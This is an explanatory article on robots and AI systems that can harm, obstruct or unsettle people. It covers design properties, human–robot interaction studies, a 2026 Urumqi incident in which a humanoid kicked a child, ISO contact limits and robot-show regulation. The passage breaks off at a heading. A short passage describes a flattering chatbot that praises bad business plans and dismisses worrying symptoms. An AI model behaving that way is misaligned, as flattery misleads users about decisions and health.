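# Non-benign machines: robots and AI systems that can harm, obstruct or unsettle people

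## What a benign machine is, and why engineers build little else

A benign machine is safe, friendly and easy for the people around it to understand, and it gives way to them. Nearly every robot or AI system that deals with people is benign, from museum guides to voice assistants. A non-benign machine lacks at least one of these properties. Its designers left it free to act in ways that may hurt, obstruct or unsettle people, though they did not build it to cause harm. Examples are a driverless car that edges into a gap instead of waiting and an artist's robot with a gripper that could bite.

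The word "benign" comes from a passing remark in *A survey of socially interactive robots* (Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, 2003), which reviewed robots for which social contact with people plays a key role. Most research, it said, had gone into "benign" social behaviour, so designers usually cast social robots as assistants, companions or pets, besides the older role of servant. The survey didn't define the word or count projects. The longer version, a technical report with the same title (Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, 2002), supports the remark. The robots it describes guide museum visitors, serve snacks in a penguin costume, teach children and remind elderly people of their daily tasks.

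A robot can be social without being benign. The definition that Fong and his co-authors quote requires a social robot to recognise others, interact with them, have a history of its own experience, communicate and learn. People do all of this, and they also quarrel, refuse and get in each other's way.

Paul Granjon, a Cardiff artist who builds robots for performances, took up the remark in *This Machine Could Bite* (2017). He read "benign" as a set of rules requiring machines to be safe, friendly and legible so that people find them easy to deal with. He used "non-benign" for the wide range of behaviour, friendly as well as aggressive, that becomes possible when a designer drops those rules. He said explicitly that the word does not mean malign.

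His three properties leave out a fourth, deference to comfort, which matters in most real disputes about robots. A machine with this property changes or stops what it is doing because a person nearby would find it unpleasant.

### Four properties that come apart

Safety means the machine does not injure anyone. Engineers can build it into the materials, as in soft robots that yield on contact, or into the software. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a robot arm that works next to a person. A camera tracks the person's hand, and a neural network predicts where the hand will go next. The controller then looks for a plane between the hand and the robot arm. It accepts only motions that end, a short moment ahead, with the arm at rest. If the hand and the arm do collide, the arm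 should already have stopped, so it adds no force of its own.

Friendliness is a matter of manner, and designers usually convey it through a face, a voice or a rounded body, though a friendly machine need not smile. Fong and colleagues report a survey of 134 people in which respondents preferred a round, machine-like household robot with a serious personality.

A machine is legible if people can tell its goal from its behaviour. Legibility differs a little from predictability. For example, a robot arm may swing wider than usual to show which of two cups it is reaching for, which makes its goal clearer but its movement less predictable.

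Deference to comfort often concerns distance. People feel uneasy when another person or a robot enters their personal space, and the study of such distances is called proxemics. A deferential robot takes a wider path or slows down. It must act on an estimate of how somebody feels, which obeying an order to stop doesn't require.

Roboticists already treat several of these properties as separate goals. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) lists safety, comfort, legibility and politeness among eight principles for robots that move among people, and notes that they overlap. The eighth principle, context, determines how much weight the other seven get. The paper's example is a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, where politeness matters less than delivering the drug. Such a robot can be safe and announce itself at every corner,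 yet not slow down for a visitor who dislikes being hurried aside.

An experiment in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) gives a measure of the gap between safety and comfort. The researchers sent a wheeled robot down a hallway towards 32 volunteers, one at a time, with a laser scanner that would shut it down before a collision. Half of the volunteers met the robot at 1.4 metres per second, roughly walking pace, and half at 2.8. Each volunteer passed it five times and rated every encounter from 1, most dangerous, to 5, most comfortable. Although the robot had the same emergency stop at both speeds, the average rating was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher. Not all of that difference is mere feeling, because a faster robot is also harder to stop, and the scale mixes fear of injury with unease.

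People who rate a robot may also fail to distinguish these properties. In *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), a study of perceived robot safety, participants who felt calmer and more comfortable and found the robot more predictable also judged it safer. A safety questionnaire may therefore measure comfort instead.

A robot can be physically safe but unfriendly. Londoño, Röfer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Doing Right by Not Doing Wrong in Human-Robot Collaboration* that a robot can leave people feeling disrespected, rejected or humiliated without touching them. A gentle machine can also be hard to understand. Granjon's example is *Fish-Bird* (2006), an artwork in which wheelchair-like robots glide about and drop poetic notes, while visitors never quite learn what the robots are meant to do.

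### Hard cases

A robot dentist is a good test of the definition above, because dentistry hurts and people still want it. In 2024 the US company Perceptive completed the first fully automated dental procedure on a human, in Barranquilla, Colombia, as Buckup (2024) reported in *First fully automated robotic dental surgery completed*. The system combines 3D imaging with a robotic arm. Perceptive hopes to fit a crown in 15 minutes, though according to Dentistry's *'Robot dentist' completes first dental procedure* (2024) the machine still needed regulatory approval before it could treat patients routinely. If such an arm kept drilling when the patient winced, it would be non-benign in that one respect, because it would not defer to the patient's comfort. Continuing would still be right, since a half-drilled tooth is worse than a few more seconds of pain. The label carries no blame, because the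 patient agreed to the pain beforehand and gets a mended tooth for it.

An alarm clock is designed to be unpleasant. It makes no allowance for the sleeper's comfort but stops as soon as someone presses the off button, so deference to comfort and obedience need separate names. It is also about as mild as a non-benign machine can be, since the person it disturbs usually set it.

"Benign" and "non-benign" describe how a machine behaves towards people. The words apply to a robotic mower that detects a child on the grass and then either stops or carries on. An ordinary lawnmower is dangerous, since it can cut off a toe, but it is neither benign nor non-benign because it does not respond to people at all.

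The flattering chatbot fails in the opposite way. It is friendly, always gives way, and is enjoyable to use, but it can do more damage than the mower if it praises a bad business plan or agrees that a worrying symptom is nothing. Its legibility is also poor, because users cannot tell deserved praise from automatic praise. A pleasant machine is therefore not necessarily benign, and studies that measure only how much people liked a machine cannot show whether it was good for them.

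Granjon leaves military robots out of his discussion because humans supervise them. He cites statements by officers, manufacturers and policy researchers from 2003 to 2014 that armed forces insist on an operator who controls the weapon or at least stands by to override it. Supervision seems the wrong reason to exclude these robots, since an army could loosen it, and they would then belong in the discussion even though their purpose hadn't changed. Purpose is a more stable criterion for calling a machine malign. A malign machine is one whose purpose is to injure or wrong the people it meets. An armed robot that targets people is malign in this sense however closely someone watches it, and whether or not its use is justified. A chatbot that swindles pensioners is also malign, but an unarmed military robot that carries supplies is not.

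Malfunctioning machines are often confused with non-benign ones. A malfunctioning machine does something its designers did not intend, such as swinging an arm through a space that should have been clear. A machine is non-benign because of what its makers knowingly allowed in the design, so a benign robot that breaks is still benign. The injury may be identical, but an engineer can repair a fault, whereas somebody has to defend or reverse a design choice.

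Disobedience is also distinct from being non-benign. A machine may fail to carry out an instruction for a benign reason, as when a robot arm will not move because a hand is in the way. Conversely, a robot can crowd, block and scold people but still stop as soon as anyone tells it to. That stop command makes the other behaviour of many non-benign designs tolerable.

### Why engineers build so few of them

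The most obvious reason is commercial, since few buyers want a machine that gets in their way. Granjon thinks it understandable that most engineers have little interest in non-benign social machines, because their projects must be safe and meet consumers' needs. His example of what sells is Baxter, an industrial robot that Rethink Robotics launched in 2012, which has a friendly face and is safe to stand beside. Product law also favours benign machines. But the commercial reason applies only to products, and not to all of them, because the buyer is not always the person who encounters the machine. The market protects bystanders only if their complaints reach the buyer. A shopping centre that buys a patrol robot, for example, may be content for it to unsettle people who loiter.

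Scientific method is another kind of obstacle to building non-benign machines. An experiment needs behaviour that the researcher can repeat and measure, so that a difference between two groups of participants comes from the one thing that varied. Jafari and colleagues held the robot's speed constant within each group, and Lopez and colleagues changed only two settings of their arm. An open-ended interaction has no script, and the machine's responses are not all fixed in advance, so every participant has a different encounter. In their textbook *Human–Robot Interaction*, Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues (2024) recommend replication as a guard against chance results, but concede that researchers almost never repeat such experiments. Controlled experiments can still include non-benign machines if their behaviour is repeatable, such as a robot that blocks a doorway for exactly ten seconds every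 time. Jafari and colleagues chose high speeds to push pedestrians to their limits. Controlled experiments are poorly suited to unpredictable machines, which are the kind Granjon cares about. Qualitative methods, which the textbook also covers, suit such encounters better.

Engineers also have a professional duty to the public, not only to the client. Under the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of several to which Bartneck and colleagues refer researchers, members are to avoid harm and put the public good first. This duty applies much more widely than market pressure, since it covers free prototypes as well as products, and passers-by as well as customers. But it mainly concerns safety. It gives an engineer strong grounds against building a robot that may break a wrist, and much weaker grounds against building one that is brusque. For the hospital robot with the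 emergency drug, concern for the public even favours the brusque machine.

Most academic projects also need approval from a research ethics board. According to Bartneck and colleagues, participants must usually give informed consent before the study begins, researchers must look after their physical and psychological safety, and many journals will not publish work that lacks ethics approval. Boards can allow discomfort and even deception. The university's board approved the hallway study, in which volunteers believed that the robot drove itself while a hidden operator steered it. A machine whose behaviour nobody can foresee is harder to approve, because consent depends on telling people what to expect. Tests in public places, such as shopping malls, are harder still because passers-by have not given consent.

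The boards oversee only research, so a company that releases a robot onto the pavement, or an artist who shows one in a private gallery, may never go before an ethics committee. But the principle behind the boards, that nobody should bear a risk for someone else's purposes without agreeing to it, also applies outside research.

The last reason is that people trust and accept machines that make them comfortable. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence from a comparison of two versions of the same robot arm. The adaptive version slowed in steps as a person came nearer, down to 30 per cent of its normal speed, and steered around anyone who came very close. The non-adaptive version kept the same speed and path whatever the person did. Sixteen people from the researchers' university worked beside both versions, in random order. They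 built a small Lego model and handed it to the arm, which came to collect every 35 seconds.

Afterwards the sixteen participants filled in a standard questionnaire on how demanding the work had felt. Workload averaged 8.36 with the adaptive arm and 9.65 with the other, a difference of 1.29 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 2.27). Fifteen participants preferred the adaptive arm. One participant said it was frightening that the other version ignored them and moved fast.

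The result is believable, but the study leaves other explanations open. The researchers had explained the adaptive functions beforehand, so participants could guess which version was meant to be better. The adaptive arm also moved at about two thirds of the other's speed on average, and some participants found it quieter. They may have preferred it because it was slow and quiet, rather than because it responded to them. Testing a third version that was always slow would have separated these explanations. Participants' pupil size, which the researchers used as a physical sign of mental effort, did not differ overall between the versions, although it did in some close encounters. Three of the fifteen participants said they would probably switch to the non-adaptive arm if they had a high production target to meet.

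A larger and newer experiment complicates the picture. Lopez and colleagues had 111 people each work with four versions of an arm, which either slowed down or sped up as it moved out of the person's way, and did so at a short or a long distance. Neither factor changed the reported workload. The arm that slowed down, the more cautious-looking one, struck people as more hesitant and weaker, and also as more fragile and rougher. (The last two results are shaky, since the researchers tested ten pairs of adjectives and some were likely to differ by chance.)

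The two findings conflict less than they appear to. In the Lego study, one arm made room for people and the other did not. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, all the versions made room, and they differed only in how they did it. The most likely explanation is that people want a machine to keep out of their way and prefer that it do so decisively rather than timidly.

Acceptance matters for any machine that depends on people being willing to be near it, which includes most products and workplace robots. It matters much less for an artwork that visitors seek out because it is unnerving, or for a machine whose owner wants people to leave.

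Of these reasons, only the duty to avoid harm and the principle of consent, which ethics boards enforce in research, apply to every non-benign machine. The rest depend on whether somebody is selling the machine, running an experiment with it or hoping that people will like it. An engineer therefore faces a moral objection to building a robot that could injure a stranger, but mostly practical objections to building one that merely annoys a willing adult.

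### Five questions

Since the label alone settles so little, the useful thing is to ask the same five questions of every such machine.

1. **Which property did the designers drop?** A robot that may injure people needs a different defence from one that is merely rude, obscure or stubborn. Some machines lack several properties at once.
2. **Who is exposed?** A participant has chosen to deal with the machine, like the patient in the dentist's chair. A bystander just happens to be near it. Many machines have both, and designers tend to think about the first.
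3. **Did those people agree?** Agreement counts for more if they knew what the machine might do and could leave or stop it. Walking down a street where a robot is on trial is not agreement.
4. **Who gains?** With the alarm clock, the person who suffers the noise also gets to work on time. With the patrol robot, the owner gains and the loiterer bears the unpleasantness.
5. **What is the worst outcome?** This asks how bad things could get, and only afterwards how likely that is. A robot that startles people every day may be easier to defend than one that almost never moves suddenly but could break a child's arm when it does.

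## A humanoid that kicked a child, and the rules on contact and stress

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot in a blue clown wig was giving a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region, when one of its spinning kicks hit a small boy in the abdomen. The robot seems to have been meant only to entertain. Engineers have written detailed rules on how hard a robot may touch a person, but they wrote them for factories, where the people nearby are working adults.

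### The kick in Urumqi

The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists the date and the venue, the amusement park of the Urumqi Botanical Garden, under *Incident 1536*. Johnson (2026) described the footage in *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park*. Children and adults stood around the robot, which threw a few punches, turned in a circle, then raised its leg and kicked the boy. He clutched his chest and doubled over, and another child held on to his shirt as he sank to the ground. Some people laughed, and no adult appeared to go to him straight away. The robot took a few steps back, stood still for some seconds and then backed off again.

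The boy's mother said he escaped serious injury and complained that staff were "slow to react", according to a Shanghai Daily report cited in *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026). *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (無綫新聞, 2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster TVB, reported that his parents later went to the police and that critics faulted the park for not apologising.

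The robot was probably a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. The AI Incident Database lists that identification as likely, while Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, states it as fact, citing Chinese outlets such as Sohu. The rest of Lim's account follows the South Korean news agency Yonhap. According to Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot*, the G1 is about 132 centimetres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, so it is not much taller than the children who come to watch it.

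Accounts differ on whether the boy did anything to cause the accident. In Lim's version he leaned in close, whereas Futurism thought he had done nothing wrong and was just in the wrong place. China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) reported in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) that the park had put up no solid barrier and that many children were watching from close by. The disagreement therefore matters less than it seems to, since a five-year-old can't know how close is too close without a line on the ground.

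It is also unclear who or what controlled the kick. The parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). RT is a Russian state broadcaster and a weak source, but the claim is plausible and fits Lim's statement that such shows use programmed moves. A person can trigger the kick by remote control, and software then carries it out.

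The widely seen remark that the robot was functioning "as intended" deserves little weight. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) attributed it to engineers in a line under the headline, but the article names no engineer and gives no source for the words. The AI Incident Database records that nobody has established the exact cause. Even if the remark is genuine, the engineers could have meant only that the robot performed the kick it had learned, not that anyone intended the kick to land on a child.

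### Other accidents at shows

The worst reported injury came in November 2025, seven months before Urumqi, when a Unitree robot at the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. China Newsweek reported that the operator was still in a training and rehearsal phase, and that the family asked several times for proof of qualifications and training but never received any. The case drew wide attention only in August 2026, around the time the family and the museum settled.

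In March 2026 a dancing robot hit a child in the face with its arm in a shopping mall. Lim placed this at a festival in Shanxi, but *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, places it in the neighbouring province of Shaanxi. The robot did not detect the child. NDTV described footage of the robot inside a cordoned-off area, still dancing as its handlers pulled it away.

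Another cordon failed that month in Linyi, Shandong province. Four humanoids were performing on a stage behind warning tape, and staff repeatedly told people to keep back. Some children climbed over the tape to touch the robots, and a robot in the middle of a martial-arts sequence kicked one boy. A representative of the rental company said that a robot cannot promptly interrupt a move once it has received the command. The business daily Yicai recalled the case in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026), an article on who is responsible for such accidents.

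In other cases the robot left its place. In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall strayed from its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered bruising, according to China Newsweek. A few months later, in a mall in Hunan, a dancing robot walked towards the audience without warning and toppled forward. A woman named He threw herself over her four-year-old daughter, and the robot cut her nose badly enough to leave a scar. She told Beijing Daily that there was no solid barrier and that no safety officer stepped in before it hit her (母, 2026, *机器人双节“上岗”成流量担当*). Another G1, according to Futurism, lost its balance in front of a crowd, thrashed about on the ground and made a man's nose bleed.

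Headlines often call such events attacks, and a few look like attacks on film. A humanoid in a Russian electronics shop kicked and punched after a customer pushed it, and several employees had to restrain it, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026). It may have been trying to keep its balance, since a robot that has learned to stay upright may swing its limbs violently to recover from a push. A bystander would find that hard to tell from fighting, even if the robot could not recognise whom it was hitting. In Xi'an, a robot unexpectedly hugged a student during a dance, without injuring her. The OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes this to interference from drone signals.

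These reports can't establish an accident rate, because newspapers pick up the cases with good video and the number of shows is large. A single rental platform used nearly a thousand robots in almost 200 performances in the first week of October 2026, according to the Beijing Daily article, and families with children made up more than 80 per cent of the audience. The reports are better evidence of how accidents happen. In most of them, either there was no solid barrier between the robot and the crowd or children could get past the barrier.

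### Danger without a non-benign design

A robot can learn to kick without learning anything about the people around it. Before a televised robot boxing match, Unitree recorded the movements of professional kick-boxers and trained robots to reproduce them in a virtual world, as the company's director Wang Qixin explained in Asia Times. Such training typically rewards a robot for matching the recorded movements and staying on its feet. Unless someone adds spectators to the virtual world, it doesn't teach the robot to hold back a kick when a child steps forward. In that match, trainers steered the robots with joysticks, and the blows were more like pushes than strikes. But a push that hardly moves a 35-kilogram robot can knock down a toddler.

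Stopping in mid-kick is also difficult. The robot is standing on one foot while its other leg and trunk turn, and it needs the rest of the movement to regain its balance. If it froze halfway, it might fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The rental company in Linyi may have meant this, though the software may simply have had no command for interrupting a routine.

Adding sensors would help only to a point. Zhou Di, an engineer quoted in the Yicai article, says a show should not rely on the robot to recognise danger, because crowds block its sensors and children dart about. He also says many shows leave the robot's joint torque and range of movement at their maximum for effect, although engineers know how to reduce them.

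During a fixed routine, the Urumqi robot is neither benign nor non-benign, because it responds to people no more than an ordinary lawnmower does. But it has a face and a clown wig, so spectators see a small performer and assume that it sees them too, which makes the machine very hard to judge correctly. Its friendly appearance increased the danger by drawing children closer.

Zhou's point about full strength complicates this. If a show's operators know that children will stand within reach and that they could weaken the kick, then its force is their choice rather than a malfunction, and the robot is close to being a non-benign machine.

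### What counts as a tolerable blow

Factories used to keep robots behind fences. When manufacturers began to sell arms that could work beside people, standards bodies had to decide how much contact was acceptable. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gave its answer in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a supplement to its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218. It describes four ways of sharing a space with a robot:

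- The robot stops whenever a person enters its area.
- A person guides the robot by hand.
- The robot slows down or stops to keep a minimum distance from people.
- The robot may touch people, but its design and controls keep the force and pressure of any contact below set limits. ISO calls this power and force limiting.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added these rules to the main standard. It also uses the term "collaborative applications" rather than "collaborative robots", because the same arm may be harmless with a rubber gripper and lethal with a knife. Likewise, operating a G1 three metres away behind a fence is a different application from operating the same robot in the middle of a crowd.

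For power and force limiting, ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for different parts of the body. It distinguishes clamping, in which the robot traps a body part against something, from brief contact, in which the body can recoil. Except at the head, the limits for brief contact are twice those for clamping.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a small probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. They slowly raised the pressure until each volunteer reported that the feeling was turning into pain. ISO set each limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded values. Three quarters of the volunteers reported pain at or below that level, so a robot that stays within the pressure limits may still hurt many people slightly.

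The force limits are instead based on a review of 188 earlier publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries such as bruises. The force limit for the abdomen, which matters most for the Urumqi kick, therefore comes from research on injury, although people often describe all of the ISO limits as pain thresholds.

Both sets of limits concern adults of working age. Repeating the Mainz experiment on five-year-olds to set limits for robot shows would be unethical. Scaling down the adult figures would be guesswork, because a child's ribs are more flexible than an adult's and protect the organs behind them less well.

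### From a force limit to a speed limit

An engineer can't easily control the force of an accidental collision directly, but can limit the robot's speed. ISO/TS 15066 relates speed to force with a simple model in which the robot is a moving mass and the human body is another mass with a spring in front of it.

Only the motion of the two masses relative to each other can compress the spring. The energy of that motion is ½μv², where v is the relative speed and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the mass m₁ of the body part and the mass m₂ of the robot part:

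μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

At the deepest point of the collision the two masses move together for an instant, and the spring has absorbed all of this energy. A spring of stiffness k that is compressed by a distance x holds an energy of ½kx² and pushes back with a force F = kx. Substituting x = F/k gives an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force at or below F:

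½μv² = F²/2k, so v = F/√(μk)

For the abdomen, ISO/TS 15066 sets a limit of 110 newtons for clamping and twice that, 220 newtons, for brief contact. It gives the abdomen a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre (10,000 newtons per metre) and the body an effective mass of 40 kilograms. If the moving leg has an effective mass of 3 kilograms, the reduced mass is 40 × 3 / 43, or about 2.8 kilograms, and the speed limit is 220 / √(2.8 × 10,000), or about 1.3 metres per second. At that speed the foot would sink 22 millimetres into the abdomen and deliver about 2.4 joules.

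The same calculation for other parts of the body, again with a 3-kilogram leg, gives these limits:

| Body part | Clamping limit (N) | Brief contact limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective body mass (kg) | Speed limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | none permitted | 75 | 4.4 | none |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 | 1.1 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 | 1.3 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.6 |

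The row for the face matters most for shows, where a kick that would reach an adult's hip can hit a small child in the mouth. The specification allows no brief impact to the face at any speed, so the blows in Xiangyang and Shaanxi would have broken the limit however gentle they were.

The least certain input is the effective mass of 3 kilograms. For a robot arm, ISO/TS 15066 adds the payload to half the mass of the moving parts, so 3 kilograms would suit a 6-kilogram leg swinging from a stationary body. In a spinning kick, the whole robot moves. Half of the G1's 35 kilograms is 17.5, which lowers the speed limit for contact with the abdomen to about 0.6 metres per second. The true effective mass is probably between 3 and 17.5 kilograms, since the trunk turns but does not travel towards the victim.

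The formula gives a slightly higher speed limit for contact with a child than with an adult. If the effective mass of the body falls from 40 kilograms to 10 and everything else stays the same, the permitted speed rises from 1.3 to about 1.5 metres per second, because a lighter body gives way more easily. The mechanics are correct, but the result is bad safety advice because the force limit should also change for a child. Nobody has a well-founded number for that limit.

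### How fast was the kick?

Press reports of the Urumqi kick give no speed, but we can estimate it roughly. If the robot's foot was 0.6 metres from the axis of its spin, which is reasonable for a robot of that height, it travelled about 1.9 metres in half a turn. If the half-turn took half a second, the foot moved at about 3.8 metres per second, nearly three times the limit of 1.3 metres per second for contact with an adult worker. To stay below that limit, the robot would have to spend more than 1.4 seconds on the half-turn, which is practically incompatible with an energetic spinning kick.

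The most repeated number about the incident is a force of about 100 newtons. Lim wrote that the G1 kicks with this force, comparable to the impact of a 10-kilogram object, and gave no source. The force of a robot's kick depends on how fast the foot is moving and what it hits, so a single number can't describe it. The comparison is also flawed, because 100 newtons is roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object at rest, while the force of an impact depends on speed.

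In the spring model, a foot would produce a peak force of 100 newtons at only 0.6 metres per second, slower than a stroll. That force would also be less than half the ISO limit for a brief blow to an adult's abdomen, which is hard to reconcile with the internal organ damage that experts warned of in the same article. At 3.8 metres per second, the model gives about 630 newtons. This figure is also very rough, because the foot would have to sink in more than 6 centimetres, and a real abdomen stops behaving like a simple spring well before that.

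The 100 newtons may be a garbled torque figure. Futurism reported that the G1's joints can produce over 100 newton-metres of torque, or twisting strength, and Dezeen gives a maximum of 120. At the end of a 0.6-metre leg, 120 newton-metres could hold a steady push of 200 newtons, but the force of a kick depends mainly on how fast the leg is already moving.

### Fright as a legal harm

A robot can also do harm without touching anyone. In March 2026 a woman in her seventies went to hospital in Macau after a humanoid frightened her in the street. According to *Macau* (2026), by the Portuguese news agency Lusa, the robot belonged to a tutoring centre, which was using it for advertising with an employee at the controls. Her case came up in Hong Kong's legislature two days after the Urumqi kick. According to the TVB report, the lawmaker Wong Kam-fai asked whether developers should have to keep records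 of their robots' decisions. The technology secretary, Sun Dong, promised only to monitor the field and act when necessary.

European law is more specific. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, sets the safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine in the EU. Section 1.3.7 of Annex III, on moving parts, covers both dangerous contact and psychological stress from interacting with a machine. Manufacturers must adapt their precautions against both to whether people only share a space with the machine or interact with it directly.

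The older Machinery Directive already required manufacturers to reduce psychological stress, but only as a matter of ergonomics for the machine's operator. The new wording groups stress with crushing and impact as something a moving machine can do to people near it. Section 1.1.6 also comes close to making legibility a legal duty. Where relevant, machines that act with some autonomy must respond to people appropriately and communicate what they are about to do in a way that operators can understand.

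The regulation sets no limit on stress. There is a table of contact limits in newtons, but no agreed unit for stress. A manufacturer could collect comfort ratings, as Jafari and colleagues did in their hallway experiment, but it would have no threshold to judge them against. To meet the duty, manufacturers will probably have to show that they considered stress and took sensible steps, such as slower approaches and clear signals.

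The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies after harm has occurred. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by a defective product, even if they were not careless, and covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. Personal injury now expressly includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. A child who develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder after a robot knocks her down might therefore have a claim, though a child who is only startled and cries has none under that wording.

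A robot's maker might not be liable for an injury, because the victim must still show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. If the Macau robot did exactly what the tutoring centre's employee told it to, the employee may be at fault. A maker that sells a kicking robot for use in crowds would have a weaker defence, because courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product.

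The lawyer Luo Sikai divides the blame similarly under Chinese law in the Yicai article. He argues that in the Xiangyang case, the company that ran the exhibition is directly liable for its operator's mistake, and the museum has a secondary duty because it manages a public place. Unitree would be liable only if someone proved that the robot was faulty. After a traffic accident, the police issue a report that apportions responsibility, but robot accidents often have no such neutral investigator. A family that cannot reach a settlement therefore has to sue and find its own evidence.

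### Robots that fall over when they stop

Most machine safety relies on cutting the power to make a machine harmless. That roughly works for an arm that has brakes and is bolted to the floor, but a humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its joints and may collapse if someone presses the emergency stop. When a 35-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by half a metre, it releases about 170 joules, some seventy times the energy that the spring model allows for a blow to the abdomen. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but the case of the woman in Hunan shows that this can be enough to cause harm.

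ISO began work on this problem with ISO 25785-1, a standard for legged or wheeled robots that must actively balance to stay upright. In 2025 it was still an early draft. It covers industrial robots, so it would apply to humanoids working in a warehouse but not directly to a humanoid dancing in a mall.

ISO 13482 comes closer to covering robots used around the public. The 2014 edition applies to personal care robots, meaning mobile servants, machines that assist a person's movements and machines that carry people. These categories don't include a humanoid that performs kung fu, and the standard excludes toys. ISO's revision extends the subject to service robots generally, which suits performing humanoids much better, but the broader title does not itself provide the missing contact limits for children.

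China has moved faster on humanoids. In October 2026 its market regulator confirmed the approval of six national standards, according to the state broadcaster's report *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (央视网, 2026). They take effect on 1 April 2027. Most of the requirements that an expert explained in 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) concern competence. For example, a humanoid must be able to walk at 1 metre per second on flat ground and succeed in at least 90 per cent of attempts to pick up a rigid object with one arm. It must also update its sense of its own posture at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. A robot that recalculates this often can in principle change its plan many times during a single kick, but to avoid kicking a child it must also detect the child and have a safe way to end the movement.

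The same interview includes a suggested top speed of 0.5 metres per second for robots approaching people, about half an adult's strolling pace. This is sensible, since the ISO formula would allow about 0.6 metres per second at the abdomen and 0.5 at the chest if a whole G1 bumped into an adult. But the suggestion covers only walking speed, so a robot that stood still and swung its foot at several metres per second would comply with it.

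### What a public show still lacks

ISO 10218 excludes service robots that the public can access, so its contact limits do not formally apply to a show. An organiser could still adopt them, but that would rule out the kicks that people come to see. The organiser has to keep people out of reach during high-energy moves instead. The EU's Machinery Regulation exempts equipment made specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks. That exemption probably doesn't cover a general-purpose G1 that a park rents, but it might cover a humanoid built as a fairground attraction.

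No rule sets how close a child may stand to a robot, but a safe distance is easy to estimate. If a robot needs two seconds to break off a sequence and a child runs at 2 metres per second, the child can cover 4 metres before the robot can stop. The robot's leg adds another 0.6 metres, and a falling robot reaches further. Tape and a watchful employee can't reliably keep a child that far away, so Zhou Di wants solid barriers for kicks and arm swings, forced limits on torque and an emergency button within easy reach.

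Operators need no licence either. A former rental worker told Yicai that a quick learner can master the controls in an hour or two. A Beijing Daily reporter found that some venues had fixed fences, some had only warning tape and some had only staff asking people to keep their distance. A park manager told China Newsweek that his staff clear the crowd before a robot makes any large movement, but that such precautions depend entirely on each business's goodwill.

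Even well-meaning businesses have a strong incentive to let children get close to the robots. The manager of a shopping street told Beijing Daily that children run after the robots and their parents follow, which is why businesses hire the robots. A fence five metres away protects the children but takes away some of the attraction. The risk falls on children who are too young to agree to it and whose parents mostly assume that somebody has checked the machine.

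Insurance, however, could discourage careless shows by making them expensive. Some Chinese insurers already cover injuries to third parties, but Luo Sikai notes that they have almost no past claims on which to base their prices. Robot models also change quickly, and manufacturers may be unwilling to share their data.

The most developed attempt to regulate shows is a pilot scheme in a Beijing development zone. It started in August 2026 with three companies, seven robots and 14 full-time safety officers, and one of the acts is a formation dance by a version of the G1, according to *首个具身机器人演出“试错空间”落地* (Beijing News, 2026). Companies must report every performance in advance and submit its plan and content for review. Trained safety officers attend, the venue is monitored by camera, and each robot transmits its operating status in real time, according to *北京经开区创新举措助力机器人表演规范化 具身机器人演出有了“入场凭证”*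 (韩, 岳 and colleagues, People's Daily, 2026).

These conditions would have addressed much of what went wrong in Xiangyang, where a trainee operator worked without a barrier. But the scheme covers commercial performances in one district, and it is doubtful whether a museum demonstration for a kindergarten class would count as one. It also relies on electronic fences to keep a robot in its area. These would have helped in Chengdu and Hunan, where the robot approached people, but would not have stopped the children in Linyi from going up to it.

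## Art robots that are free to be unfriendly or dangerous

Paul Granjon has also built a robot that kicks him in live performances. Furman (2003) is a hairy machine about six feet tall, with a foot of metal and epoxy and a leg powered by compressed air. Granjon introduces it to the audience, then lets it knock him onto a gym mattress with a single karate-style kick. Like the robot in Urumqi, Furman carries out a fixed movement whoever is standing there, but Granjon knows what is coming and has agreed to it.

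Granjon calls Furman non-benign, but also a simple automaton. His larger ambition was a machine that could both hurt someone and learn, so that nobody could predict what it would do. His reasons for wanting one are the most explicit case for building non-benign robots on purpose.

### The argument
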